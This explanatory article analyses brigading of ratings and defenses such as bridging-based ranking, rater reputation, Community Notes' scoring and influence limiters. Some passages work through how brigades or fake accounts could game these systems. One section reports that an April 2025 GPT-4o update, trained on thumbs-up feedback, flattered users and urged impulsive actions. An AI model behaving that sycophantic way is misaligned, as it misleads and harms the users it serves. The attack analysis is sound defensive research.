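# Bridging-based ranking and rater reputation as defenses against brigading

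## Brigading, and why a plain average of ratings cannot resist it

Online services use ratings to decide what people see. Shops show a product's average star rating, the discussion site Reddit orders posts by votes for and against, and chatbot companies collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on replies. Brigading is coordinated rating by a group that wants a particular outcome, whether or not its members hold the opinions they express. It works because most rating systems add up or average the ratings they receive. Two defenses against it are bridging-based ranking, which scores an item by the support it gets from people who usually disagree, and rater reputation, which gives more weight to people whose earlier ratings turned out well. Community Notes, through which volunteers on the social network X attach corrections to posts, uses both.

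### What counts as a brigade

On Reddit, "brigading" usually means that outsiders invade one of the site's thousands of separate communities. In interviews for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), people who argue about guns there described outsiders arriving to downvote posts that fitted a community's own norms. One of them spoke of "an online army just downvoting your posts". Brigades also push posts up. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) gives the example of Digg, an early news-sharing site where only users with many friends could hope to reach the front page. The friends may well have thought they were helping, but their first votes lifted a post to where everyone else would see it.

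*Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) defines brigading more narrowly, as people working together to mass-comment, mass-post or engage in other repetitive behavior to harass or silence others. Under that policy, Meta removed a network in Italy and France that had swarmed doctors, journalists and elected officials on behalf of an anti-vaccination movement. The network combined real, duplicate and fake accounts, and the categories that follow are often mixed in this way.

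Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one person or organization controls and presents as separate people. The name goes back to Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer networks, where computers guard against a faulty machine by relying on several others at once. That protection fails if one machine can pose as many. The paper concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Averaging ratings offers much the same protection, since one person's bad judgment does little harm as long as the other ratings come from different people.

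Suppose a product receives fifty one-star ratings in a single evening. One person with fifty accounts may have left them, counting one opinion fifty times. Fifty members of a chat group may have agreed to leave them, in which case the opinions are real, but their number reflects how well the group is organized and is little evidence of what customers in general think. Or fifty customers may have complained independently about the same broken batch, and theirs are the ratings the shop wants. The entries in the database look alike in all three cases.

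Coordinated activity is hard to distinguish from independent activity. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a 2024 survey by Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, divides coordination into actors, actions and intent. Actors can misrepresent themselves and hide their intent, but their actions are usually visible and hard to falsify, so most detection methods look for accounts that do similar things at similar times. Independent people do this too, and according to the survey, the field lacks a statistical baseline for how much similarity to expect without coordination. *You Know What to Do* (2018), a study of hate raids on YouTube videos, describes a related problem. Any observer can see a sudden surge of hateful comments, but not that somebody on another site organized it.

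Platforms do not agree on which cases to act against, either. In June 2020 teenagers organized on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said, as Mannocci and colleagues recount, that the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. A rule against fake accounts does not cover the chat group. It can also penalize people with good reasons to hide, such as participants in the Arab Spring who concealed their names from the police.

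### What fifty ratings do to an average

A product with 200 honest ratings that average 4.5 stars has 900 stars in total. Fifty coordinated one-star ratings bring the total to 950 over 250 ratings, which lowers the average to 3.8. Thirty-four would have been enough to bring the average below 4, and 150 would have lowered it to 3.

If the brigade contributes a share *p* of all the ratings and always gives one star, the average falls by *p* times the distance between the honest average and one star. Here that is 0.2 × 3.5, or 0.7 of a star. The formula doesn't depend on who the raters are. *DimensionRank* (2020), a paper proposing a different way of ranking content, criticizes Reddit's vote counts for the same reason, arguing that the system makes no mathematical distinction between attackers and the community.

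Brigades also gain influence because few people vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* cites a common rule of thumb that about 90 percent of users only look, 9 percent edit or vote, and 1 percent contribute new material. By that rule, the 200 honest raters come from an audience of about 2,000. A brigade of 50, equal to 2.5 percent of that audience, supplies a fifth of the ratings.

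A brigade can also do more damage by voting early. Reddit collapses a post once its score falls to about −5, which makes it harder to see. *DimensionRank* points out that early attackers can push a post out of view before the members who would have liked it find it. They need to outnumber only the members who have voted so far, not the whole community.

An obvious fix is to replace the average with the median, the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted. If the 200 honest ratings are 100 fours and 100 fives, the median is 4.5. A single one-star rating lowers it to 4, where it stays until the brigade has added 199 one-star ratings. The 200th lowers it to 2.5, and the 201st lowers it to 1. The median therefore resists a brigade much better than the average does when the brigade is smaller than the honest crowd, but it gives no protection against a larger one.

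A supermajority rule requires a high share of approval before an item passes, which makes promotion harder but sabotage easier. Suppose that 180 of 200 honest raters approve of an item and the rule requires two thirds. Then 71 hostile votes are enough to block it, while blocking it under a simple majority rule would take more than twice as many. An item that only 20 of the 200 like needs 340 planted votes to pass, compared with about 160 under a simple majority. Like the median, a supermajority rule still gives every account equal weight, so it is unreliable when one person can control several hundred accounts.

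### Ratings that train a chatbot

Ratings can affect a chatbot without being shown to readers as a score. To train a model to behave as people would like, a developer has to combine many people's judgments of AI outputs, or of proposed rules for the AI, into one training target, a process called preference aggregation. A common tool for this is a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments to predict which outputs people prefer and then grades the chatbot's answers while the chatbot trains.

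OpenAI described how it trains its models in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its engineers first tune a model on a broad set of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they have the model write responses to a prompt, rate each response on several reward signals, and adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

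In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by that Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on Monday, April 28.

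This was a fault of the signal, not an attack. In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed several changes that had each looked good alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that thumbs data can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The checks before release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users seemed to like it.

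The episode shows that brigading has a route into a model's training. Public ratings helped train a widely used model, which the company withdrew within days of release because of its bad behavior. A coordinated group's ratings would enter the same way, though their effect would depend on how the company processes ratings before training.

### Agreement across a divide

Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, coined the term bridging-based ranking in early 2022. His target was social media feeds that rank posts by how much reaction they provoke, which in his view rewards people for being divisive, rather than brigading. He made the case in a blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), and Austin Clyde replied that same month in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (2022). Ovadya's longer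 report, *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), followed in May and defined the term as ranking that rewards behavior that bridges divides, for instance by favoring content that diverse audiences receive positively. Ovadya and Thorburn developed the idea in *Bridging Systems* (2023), where they describe diverse approval, meaning that people who would normally disagree with an item's creator, or with each other, approve of the item. They stress that this is different from approval by a majority.

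Bridging can resist a brigade that promotes an item. Suppose the 200 honest raters form two camps of 100 that usually disagree, and only ten people in each camp like a particular item. If fifty brigaders from one camp vote for it, its overall approval rises from 10 percent to 28 percent. A crude bridging rule, which scores the item by its approval rate in the camp that likes it less, keeps the score at 10 percent however many brigaders that camp contains. The same rule can do worse than a plain average when a brigade votes an item down. If 90 people in each camp like an item, fifty hostile votes in one camp lower that camp's approval, and therefore the item's score, to 60 percent, while the plain average falls to 72 percent.

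All of this assumes that opposed positions are hard to fake. A real system has to infer who belongs to which camp, usually from past votes. Polis, a consultation tool that Taiwan has used for digital policy, records each vote as agree, disagree or pass and places people close together when they vote alike, so two people with identical votes land on the same point. Because a position depends only on votes, anyone with patience can fake one. Ovadya and Thorburn expected adversaries to try fake or manipulated accounts, but could not say whether bridging would be more or less vulnerable than existing rankings. Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, judged the version in Community Notes fairly robust so far, but allowed that this might only reflect its small pool of early adopters. Proofs are scarce, perhaps partly because nobody has yet given bridging a fully rigorous definition,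 as Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) observe.

Bridging also needs people from both sides to rate the same thing, but a private chat reply is normally rated only by the person who received it. Bridging discounts one-sided support whatever the source, so members of a minority who reach the same view independently are treated the same as a brigade.

### Weight for a good record

Reputation depends on a rater's past rather than on which side the rater takes. A system can give more weight to raters whose earlier ratings turned out well, or admit only those raters. In the earlier example, a product had 200 honest ratings and fifty hostile ones. If the honest raters are all established, the brigade is all new, and a new account counts for a tenth of an established one, the average is about 4.4 instead of 3.8. YourView, a discussion site that ran in Australia before the 2013 election, used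 a similar method. Beside the raw percentage in favor of a proposal, it published a "Public Wisdom" percentage that gave the most weight to participants with the highest credibility scores. People earned credibility mainly when their comments won support from those who disagreed with them on the issue, so YourView's reputation scores rewarded bridging.

This defense assumes that a good record is hard to earn. The computer scientist Goran Konjevod argued that anyone who can create counterfeit identities can also give them fake reputations, which makes reputations meaningless. A brigade that ages its fifty accounts until each has full weight brings the score back to 3.8. The defense works to the extent that aging the accounts takes more time, money or honest work than the attacker is willing to put in.

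The weighted average above also penalizes honest newcomers, since a buyer who signs up today to report a real defect counts for a tenth. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that where people can drop a name and take a new one for almost nothing, cooperation can survive under a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from those with established reputations.

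## Community Notes on X: scoring agreement between raters who usually disagree

The volunteers behind Community Notes rate one another's notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and an algorithm uses those ratings to select which notes to show everyone. Twitter, as X was then called, began the program on January 25, 2021, as a pilot named Birdwatch. Members had to be in the United States, verify a phone number with a trusted American carrier, turn on two-factor authentication and have gone a year without rule violations. Those conditions make Sybil accounts harder to create, but fifty real people in a chat group could meet them without much trouble.

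### The 84 percent rule

Birdwatch first selected notes by supermajority. A note needed at least five ratings, with at least 84 percent of them "helpful". In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter introduced the algorithm that replaced this rule and acknowledged that outside researchers had identified the rule as vulnerable to coordinated abuse.

A brigade needed few people during the pilot. After 45 weeks contributors had written 15,368 notes, with a median of four ratings per note and an average of ten. Five friends could take an unrated note to 100 percent approval by themselves. Across all notes, 58 percent of ratings were "helpful". If six of a note's ten ratings were "helpful", 15 more supporters would bring it to exactly 84 percent. Any supermajority rule makes sabotage easier, and two hostile votes could bring a note whose ten ratings were all "helpful" down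 to 83 percent.

Even without a brigade, the percentage depended heavily on who rated the note. Contributors rated notes they came across while using Twitter normally, so an author's followers were much more likely to rate notes on that author's posts. Wojcik and colleagues also cite research suggesting that contributors tended to rate content from the opposing political side.

### Splitting a rating into parts

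The replacement starts by predicting every rating, with "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

*predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note score + (rater position × note slope)*

The global average measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful. Rater leniency measures how far one person differs from that average, since some people approve of nearly everything. Rater position represents the person's viewpoint as a number, and note slope measures how strongly support for the note depends on viewpoint. The last term multiplies these two numbers, so a note slope of −0.8 adds 0.4 to the predicted rating of someone at position −0.5 and subtracts 0.4 for someone at +0.5. The note score is the support that the other terms don't explain.

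The technique, matrix factorization, comes from recommender systems and became famous through the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. A film service uses the product of position and slope to find films that suit a particular viewer. Birdwatch uses the same product to set aside the support a note gets from like-minded raters, and gives the note a single score for everybody.

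The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It receives only the table of who rated which note and how, and a fitting procedure then looks for the set of numbers that makes this total as small as possible:

*sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (global average² + leniencies² + note scores²) + 0.03 × (positions² + slopes²)*

The first part of the total falls as the predictions get closer to the real ratings. The other parts, called regularization, penalize large numbers, which prevents extreme values for notes and raters about which there is little evidence. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the total. Two people who voted alike on many notes end up with similar positions, because similar positions predict both their records well.

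The penalty on a note's score is five times the penalty on its slope, which makes it harder for one side to publish a note alone. Suppose that everyone who rated a note sits at position −0.5 and called it helpful, and that the global average and leniency together predict 0.34. The note's score and slope have to account for the remaining 0.66. Either a high score or a steep negative slope would fit the ratings, since nobody on the other side has rated the note. The model picks the combination with the smallest total penalty. With penalties of 0.15 on the score and 0.03 on the slope, that is a score of about 0.29 and a slope of about −0.73. With 0.03 on both, it would be a score of about 0.53 and a slope of about −0.26. A note needs a score above 0.40 to appear, so this one would appear only under the equal penalties.

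Wojcik and colleagues chose the unequal penalties because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. They wanted positions and slopes to explain as much of the ratings as possible before the procedure credited a note with general appeal.

### Two notes with the same raters

A small example shows what the note score rewards. It holds the rater positions fixed, ignores regularization, and treats the global average and leniency together as a constant baseline of 0.34. Each note has 25 raters, 20 at position −0.5 and 5 at +0.5.

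All 20 raters at −0.5 call note A helpful, and all 5 at +0.5 call it not helpful, so its average rating is 1 at −0.5 and 0 at +0.5. A straight line between those points passes through 0.5 at position zero, and subtracting the baseline leaves a note score of 0.16. Fifteen of the 20 raters at −0.5 and 4 of the 5 at +0.5 call note B helpful. Its averages are 0.75 and 0.80, so the line passes through 0.775 at position zero and the note score is 0.435.

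| Note | "Helpful" at −0.5 | "Helpful" at +0.5 | Approval | Note score | Note slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 0.16 | −1 |
| A with 50 more supporters | 70 of 70 | 0 of 5 | 93% | 0.16 | −1 |
| B | 15 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 76% | 0.435 | 0.05 |

Note A has the higher approval, but only note B clears 0.40. Fifty more supporters at −0.5 would lift note A's approval to 93 percent, enough to satisfy the old 84 percent rule, but its score would stay at 0.16 because it was already clear from the 20 earlier votes that people at −0.5 like the note. Persuading three of the five raters at +0.5 to support it would have a much larger effect, raising the score to 0.46 and bringing the slope to −0.4.

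The brigade fails here because its members have the same position as the note's existing supporters. If the fifty had been at position zero, note A's score would have risen to 0.54. This is a realistic concern because regularization pulls raters with few ratings toward zero. Wojcik and colleagues therefore excluded raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five. X has since added safeguards against accounts that fake their positions to fabricate agreement with each other.

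In the real system, raters' positions are not fixed either. X estimates all the numbers together, so a brigade's votes affect its members' positions as well as the note.

### From score to status

In the 2022 version, a note with a score of at least 0.40 became "currently rated helpful", which made it visible to everyone. A note with a score of −0.08 or less became "currently rated not helpful". Notes in between stayed at "needs more ratings" and were visible only to contributors.

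X has since required a note's slope to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the variant with fifty supporters at position zero, note A scores high enough to pass, but its slope is about −0.55, so the limit keeps it off the site. The protection is only partial, because with a hundred such supporters the slope flattens to about −0.48 and note A meets both conditions.

*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists the limit among several additions to the system. X now also runs versions of the model for particular topics and groups of raters, requires a minimum surplus of "helpful" ratings, considers the reasons raters tick on the form, and drops raters with poor records between two rounds of fitting. The note score still largely separates published notes from the rest. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model, a randomly chosen published note scored higher than a randomly chosen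 rejected one 99.3 percent of the time. The figure was 88 percent when published notes were compared with all other notes, including the many undecided ones.

### Why one dimension

The model gives each rater a single position, as if all disagreement ran along one line. Wojcik and colleagues used one dimension because the pilot data contained only 124,241 ratings after filtering, and a model with more parameters might have fitted noise. A second dimension also reduced the typical prediction error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, and it made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add dimensions as the contributor base grew.

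Community Notes has grown enormously, and X still scores notes with a one-dimensional model. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a two-dimensional version to the public data of June 14, 2026, which after filtering contained 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. The first dimension matched the political left-right divide. They interpret the second, which is largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. Adding the second dimension improved predictions of held-out ratings, while a third added little.

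Two raters with the same politics may differ sharply over whether to believe a health agency. When both call a note helpful, they have agreed despite that difference, but X's one-dimensional scale places them close together, so their agreement counts for little. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, compared with 11.7 percent of those that caused the most.

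X isn't necessarily withholding good notes. The two-dimensional model gives the contested notes the same low scores as the one-dimensional model, so some of them may be less helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them. A second dimension could also make publication harder if X required agreement across both divides.

### Where zero lies on the line

A note's score is in effect the rating that a neutral person would give it, after subtracting the baseline. Neutral means position zero, and ratings alone do not determine where zero belongs, as Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* Subtracting the same amount from every rater's position, and adding that amount times each note's slope to the note's score, leaves every predicted rating the same. But it changes the scores and can change the ranking of the notes.

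If the zero point of the viewpoint scale moves to where −0.3 used to be, the score of a note with a slope of −0.4 rises from 0.30 to 0.42. The note then qualifies for display, although no rater has changed a vote.

Gamba and colleagues give an example with three raters whose viewpoints are −0.5, 0 and 2. Note A leans left and has a true quality of 0.8, while note B leans right and has one of 0.6. Moving the neutral point from 0 to 1 changes the scores to −0.2 for A and 1.6 for B, which reverses their order. They conclude that no method that uses only ratings can recover quality without explicitly or implicitly choosing whose viewpoint counts as neutral.

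In Community Notes, the penalties determine the neutral point. The penalty on positions is smallest when the positions center on zero, which pulls the neutral point toward the average rater. The penalty on note scores pulls it back. Under simplifying assumptions, Gamba and colleagues show that the neutral point settles part of the way toward the pool's average. The ranking is correct if the average contributor is neutral and a note's quality is unrelated to its slant. If the pool leans to one side, notes that lean the same way gain an advantage.

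A brigade of ordinary size would gain almost nothing from this, since a thousand recruits at +0.5 joining a million raters with an average of zero would move that average by only 0.0005. A lasting change in who volunteers could matter much more, because it would shift the standard for every note and need no coordination. The proof covers only ratings without noise and leaves out X's filters. Gamba and colleagues tested it on synthetic data because nobody can observe the true quality of real notes.

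### What Twitter's experiments measured

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. After a trial run in August 2021, they surveyed 7,387 people in December 2021 to choose among algorithms, and 15,935 in April 2022 to evaluate the winner. Each respondent saw a potentially misleading tweet from the Birdwatch pilot and was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group saw the tweet alone and the second saw it with its note, and both were asked whether the tweet was accurate and whether they agreed with its main claim. The third group saw the tweet with its note and was asked how helpful the note was.

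In December, people who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41 percent less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note. For notes that passed the 84 percent rule, the reduction was 22 percent. In April, the reduction for notes chosen by matrix factorization was about 26 percent.

The April figure is the safer estimate. Wojcik and colleagues used the December results to pick the algorithm, so its lead in December may be partly luck, and the direct comparison with the 84 percent rule comes only from that month. Both sets of notes were small, with 38 in December and 46 in April.

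The surveys also tested whether Democrats and Republicans accept the notes that the algorithm selects. Democrats found these notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes selected by the baseline methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. In the April wave, nearly 80 percent of Democrats but only close to half of Republicans called the selected notes at least somewhat helpful. The effect on belief did not differ significantly between the parties.

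The notes had no significant effect when people rated the tweet's accuracy instead of their agreement with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept a factual correction but still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth.

Twitter then ran an experiment on the live site in August and September 2022, showing notes to some randomly chosen users and withholding them from others. Users who saw the notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts they were attached to. Wojcik and colleagues think the true effect was larger, because delays in the data led them to misclassify some users. The experiment is good evidence that notes reduce sharing, but weaker evidence for bridging, because it compared showing a note with showing none, and a note chosen by some other method might have done as well.

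None of these experiments included a brigade. Wojcik and colleagues said that bridging and rater filtering gave the algorithm some inherent resistance to manipulation, but left a proper analysis to later work.

### Growth since the pilot

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) count 126.9 million ratings and 1.85 million notes in the public data of late January 2025. Raters had chosen "helpful" 59.7 percent of the time, but only 7.9 percent of the notes, about 145,000, had Helpful status. Another 4.0 percent were labeled "not helpful," and the remaining 88.1 percent still needed more ratings. The algorithm is far more selective than the raters. Many of the undecided notes may be bad or redundant, but a small group may have blocked agreement on some of them.

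By December 2, 2025, the data had grown to more than 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings from roughly 1.3 million people, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). Andreou and Sirivianos found that a small minority of raters cast most of the ratings in the June 2026 data.

The number of ratings is also growing more slowly than the number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes rose 59 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35 percent, which implies that total ratings rose only about 3 percent. With fewer ratings per note, a brigade of any given size has more influence.

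The shortage of raters is worst in small languages, where a note may never attract raters from both sides. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 7.76 percent of Greek notes and 10.85 percent of all notes. They estimate that X would publish 11.68 percent of Greek notes if those notes received as many ratings as others do, which suggests that the lower rate comes from the lack of raters rather than from how the algorithm handles Greek.

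### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta, TikTok and Google (on YouTube) have adopted similar systems, according to Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes for X's owner xAI. To their knowledge, only X and Meta have publicly disclosed a bridging algorithm for fact-checking, and both use matrix factorization.

Meta announced its version of Community Notes for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025 and has ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated on September 9, 2026, the feature is fully available only in the United States. Contributors can also sign up in 16 Latin American countries, where Meta is still testing the system and does not yet publish notes.

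Meta uses broadly the same rule, and a contributor's ratings count only after the tenth. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account in good standing that is more than six months old, with a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. They can answer only "helpful" or "not helpful", and cannot change a rating afterwards. For two weeks, a published note can disappear and reappear as ratings come in, and then Meta locks its status. If the author of a post objects to a note, Meta asks different contributors to review it. A note does not reduce the reach of the post it appears under.

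Meta explains all this in words on its page, but gives no formula, no threshold and no ratings for outsiders to download. It says it is working on how best to share such information.

X publishes its code and data, with ratings delayed by 48 hours. *Request a Note* (2025) describes an outside team's rerun of the algorithm, which matched 99.7 percent of X's note statuses. Labeling every note "needs more ratings", the status most notes have, would have matched only about 88 percent in the January 2025 data. The information on that page isn't enough for anyone outside Meta to run the same check on its system.

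Publishing the ratings also helps attackers, because anyone can download them, fit the model and estimate every rater's position and every note's score. Selvam and colleagues did this to study fabricated agreement. The 48-hour delay in publication only forces an attacker to predict the newest notes' scores instead of calculating them.

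## Contributor scores on Community Notes: giving weight to raters with a good record

The 48-hour delay also protects rater reputation, the other defense that Community Notes uses. X scores contributors on how often their ratings match the status a note ends up with, and it ignores the ratings of people who score badly. The scores would mean little if contributors could find out a note's final status before rating it.

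### Two rounds of scoring

The algorithm fits its rating model twice. The first round uses the ratings of everyone who has made at least ten and gives each note a provisional score. X then compares contributors' ratings with the statuses of the notes, drops the contributors with poor records and fits the model again to the remaining ratings.

X describes this step, in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, as giving more weight to people who are good at identifying helpful notes. In the second round the weight is either full or zero. A rater with a perfect record counts exactly as much as one who barely qualifies. To get in, a contributor has to meet these conditions, which come from a 2024 copy of the documentation and may have changed since:

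- at least ten ratings on notes that have five or more ratings, and at least one "valid" rating (explained below)
- a rater score of at least 0.66
- for anyone who has written notes with five or more ratings, an average note score of at least 0.05 and an author ratio of at least zero

The author ratio is the share of a person's notes with Helpful status minus five times the share with "not helpful" status. A contributor with eleven rated notes, of which five are Helpful and one is "not helpful", has a ratio of 5/11 − 5 × 1/11, or zero, and is not excluded. With four Helpful notes, the ratio would be negative. X still counts a "not helpful" note after its author deletes it.

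According to the documentation, both author rules remove a small percentage of raters. But a brigade could exploit them by pushing one of an opponent's notes down to "not helpful". The opponent's ratings of other people's notes would then not count in the second round until the opponent had five Helpful notes to make up for it.

### The rater score

The score for rating notes is

*rater score = (s − 10h) / t*

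where *t* is the number of valid ratings the person has made and *s* is the number of those that matched the note's final status. The letter *h* counts the notes the person called helpful that also received an extreme score for harassment or abuse, which X computes from the reasons raters tick on the form.

Someone who matched the final status in 15 of 20 valid ratings scores 0.75 and qualifies. If the same person also rated one extremely abusive note helpful, the score drops to (15 − 10)/20, or 0.25, which is far too low to qualify. Qualifying again would take 25 matching ratings in a row, or about 92 more ratings if three in four still matched.

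The flat penalty of ten strongly deters new accounts but only weakly deters the small minority of contributors who cast most of the ratings. A contributor with 750 matches in 1,000 valid ratings could endorse nine extremely abusive notes and still score exactly 0.66.

### Why only early ratings count

Without further rules, anyone could earn a good score by downloading the public data and rating old notes to match their settled status. An account that matched the status of 10 of its first 20 notes scores 0.5. A hundred correct ratings on old notes would raise that to 110/120, or 0.92, but would not be evidence of the person's judgment.

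X counts a rating toward a contributor's score only if the contributor made it within 48 hours of the note's creation, before the public data could include it, and before the note received its first status other than "needs more ratings". The note must also end up "helpful" or "not helpful", so that the rating can be compared with the outcome. For notes written before May 18, 2022, only the first five ratings count, because the system did not compute a status until a note had five.

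X makes an exception for notes that switch between "helpful" and "not helpful". It accepts ratings made before the latest switch, as long as they also fall within the 48 hours. A contributor who voted against a note already on display can therefore get credit if the note later switches to "not helpful". Late ratings still affect the note itself, because X treats valid and invalid ratings alike when scoring it.

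These rules stop copying but not guessing, which is fairly easy. About 66 percent of the settled notes that Selvam and colleagues counted in the January 2025 data were Helpful. A person who clicked "helpful" on everything, with ratings spread evenly over settled notes, would therefore score about 0.66, right at the threshold. Any penalty for an abusive note would normally push that person below it. But the threshold is low, and an attacker who rates only notes with an obvious outcome should pass it without much trouble.

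### The influence limiter

A stricter form of reputation is older than Community Notes. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami of the University of Michigan designed it for recommender systems, at a time when people could pay to have stories voted up on Digg. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a short summary from 2008, explain the algorithm they had published the year before, the influence limiter. It works on predictions for one person at a time, whom they call the target:

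1. The recommender predicts how much the target will like an item.
2. Another rater rates the item, and the algorithm records how far that rating moved the prediction.
3. The target eventually rates the item too. If the earlier rater's move brought the prediction closer to the target's own rating, the algorithm adds the improvement to that rater's balance. If the move made the prediction worse, the algorithm subtracts the damage.
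4. On the next item, the algorithm shrinks the rater's influence until the worst damage the rater could do is no larger than the balance.

Every account starts with a balance of *c/n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage the designer will tolerate. No account can do more net harm than its starting balance, so *n* accounts can do at most *c* in total. Resnick and Sami call such a system (*n*, *c*)-robust. They prove this limit under mild technical assumptions about the attack, without assuming anything about what share of the raters is honest.

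Predictions run from 0 (the target dislikes the item) to 1 (the target likes it), and error is the squared distance between the prediction and the truth. For example, a designer who wants to limit the total damage from an attacker with 100 accounts to 1 would give each account a starting balance of 0.01. A new rater then likes an item that has a prediction of 0.5, which would raise the prediction to 0.9 without the limiter. If the target disliked the item, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.81, an increase of 56 times the rater's balance. The limiter therefore lets the prediction rise only to about 0.51.

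If the target likes the item, the rater's balance grows to about 0.02. If the same thing happens on six more items, the balance grows to 0.04, 0.07, 0.14, 0.25, 0.41 and then 0.63. After these seven successes, the rater can move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9.

An attacker could build up that balance on purpose and then use all 0.63 of it to mislead the target. But the attacker would first have improved the target's predictions by 0.62, so the net harm would be only 0.01. An attacker can therefore still age fifty accounts until they have full weight, but has to do about as much good as harm.

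The Community Notes score has no such accounting. It counts matches regardless of how much effect each rating had. A rater who matched the final status on 90 of 100 notes can go against it on 36 more before dropping below 0.66, and can save those votes for the notes that matter most to a campaign.

A more serious difference is that the influence limiter scores raters against the target's own later rating, which a brigade doesn't control, while Community Notes scores them against a note's final status, which the raters themselves produce. If a brigade gets a note published, its members' scores go up because they matched the final status, and the people who resisted them lose points. X relies on bridging to prevent this, but in simulations the filter fails once there are enough hostile raters.

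### The price in honest information

Resnick and Sami point out that a recommender could be perfectly secure if it threw away all ratings and recommended at random, so what matters is how much information a system discards to reach a given level of security. They proved that the influence limiter discards at most on the order of log(*n/c*) information from an honest rater, summed over all the items that person rates.

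The logarithm arises because a good rater's balance in the example roughly doubles with each success, so a starting balance 100 times smaller takes only about seven more successes to make up. Protecting against 10,000 accounts instead of 100 therefore means that an honest newcomer has to be right fourteen times, instead of seven, before reaching full influence.

Resnick and Sami then proved that no other design can do fundamentally better, because any (*n*, *c*)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of the order of log(*n/c*) from every genuine rater. Their proof considers an attacker whose accounts rate at random. For the first several ratings, a lucky guesser looks the same as a well-informed rater, so a system that limits the guesser must also limit the informed rater.

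With the Community Notes threshold of 0.66, a contributor who flips a coin on every note has a 50 percent chance of qualifying after one valid rating, a 17 percent chance after ten and a 6 percent chance after twenty. A conscientious contributor who matches the final status three times out of four in the long run still has a 21 percent chance of being below the threshold after twenty valid ratings. A lower threshold would let in more coin flippers, and a higher one would shut out more conscientious contributors. Separating the two groups more reliably takes a longer record, but requiring one keeps out honest newcomers.

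X's choice looks lenient because an account can enter the second round with ten ratings, including just one valid rating that matched. Fifty accounts could therefore qualify with 500 ratings in total.

As *n* grows without limit, so does log(*n/c*). If an attacker can create any number of accounts, a robust recommender has to discard everything it learns from honest people, and Resnick and Sami conclude that a useful one is impossible. X's phone check helps in practice because it puts some limit on *n*, though it doesn't prove that a contributor is honest. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) later proposed a protocol that limits the damage each dishonest user can do, but not tightly enough to deter an attacker with many accounts.

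The influence limiter also has a gap, because it holds raters accountable only for the immediate change in a prediction. A rating can also distort later predictions as more ratings arrive. Resnick and Sami considered this a greater threat for recommender systems than for prediction markets, since an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out those later effects. X publishes its algorithm, so the same concern would apply there.

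### Which rules can resist Sybil accounts

An attacker with many accounts can also have them vouch for one another. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation rule can withstand this, but some asymmetric ones can (as stated in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, 2026). A rule is symmetric if relabeling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged (Traupman, *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*), so the scores depend only on the pattern of who rated or helped whom.

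An attacker can exploit a symmetric rule by building a copy of the whole network out of fake accounts, with the same links between them. Because the copy has the same structure as the original, the rule must give the fake counterpart of the most respected member the same score as the real one.

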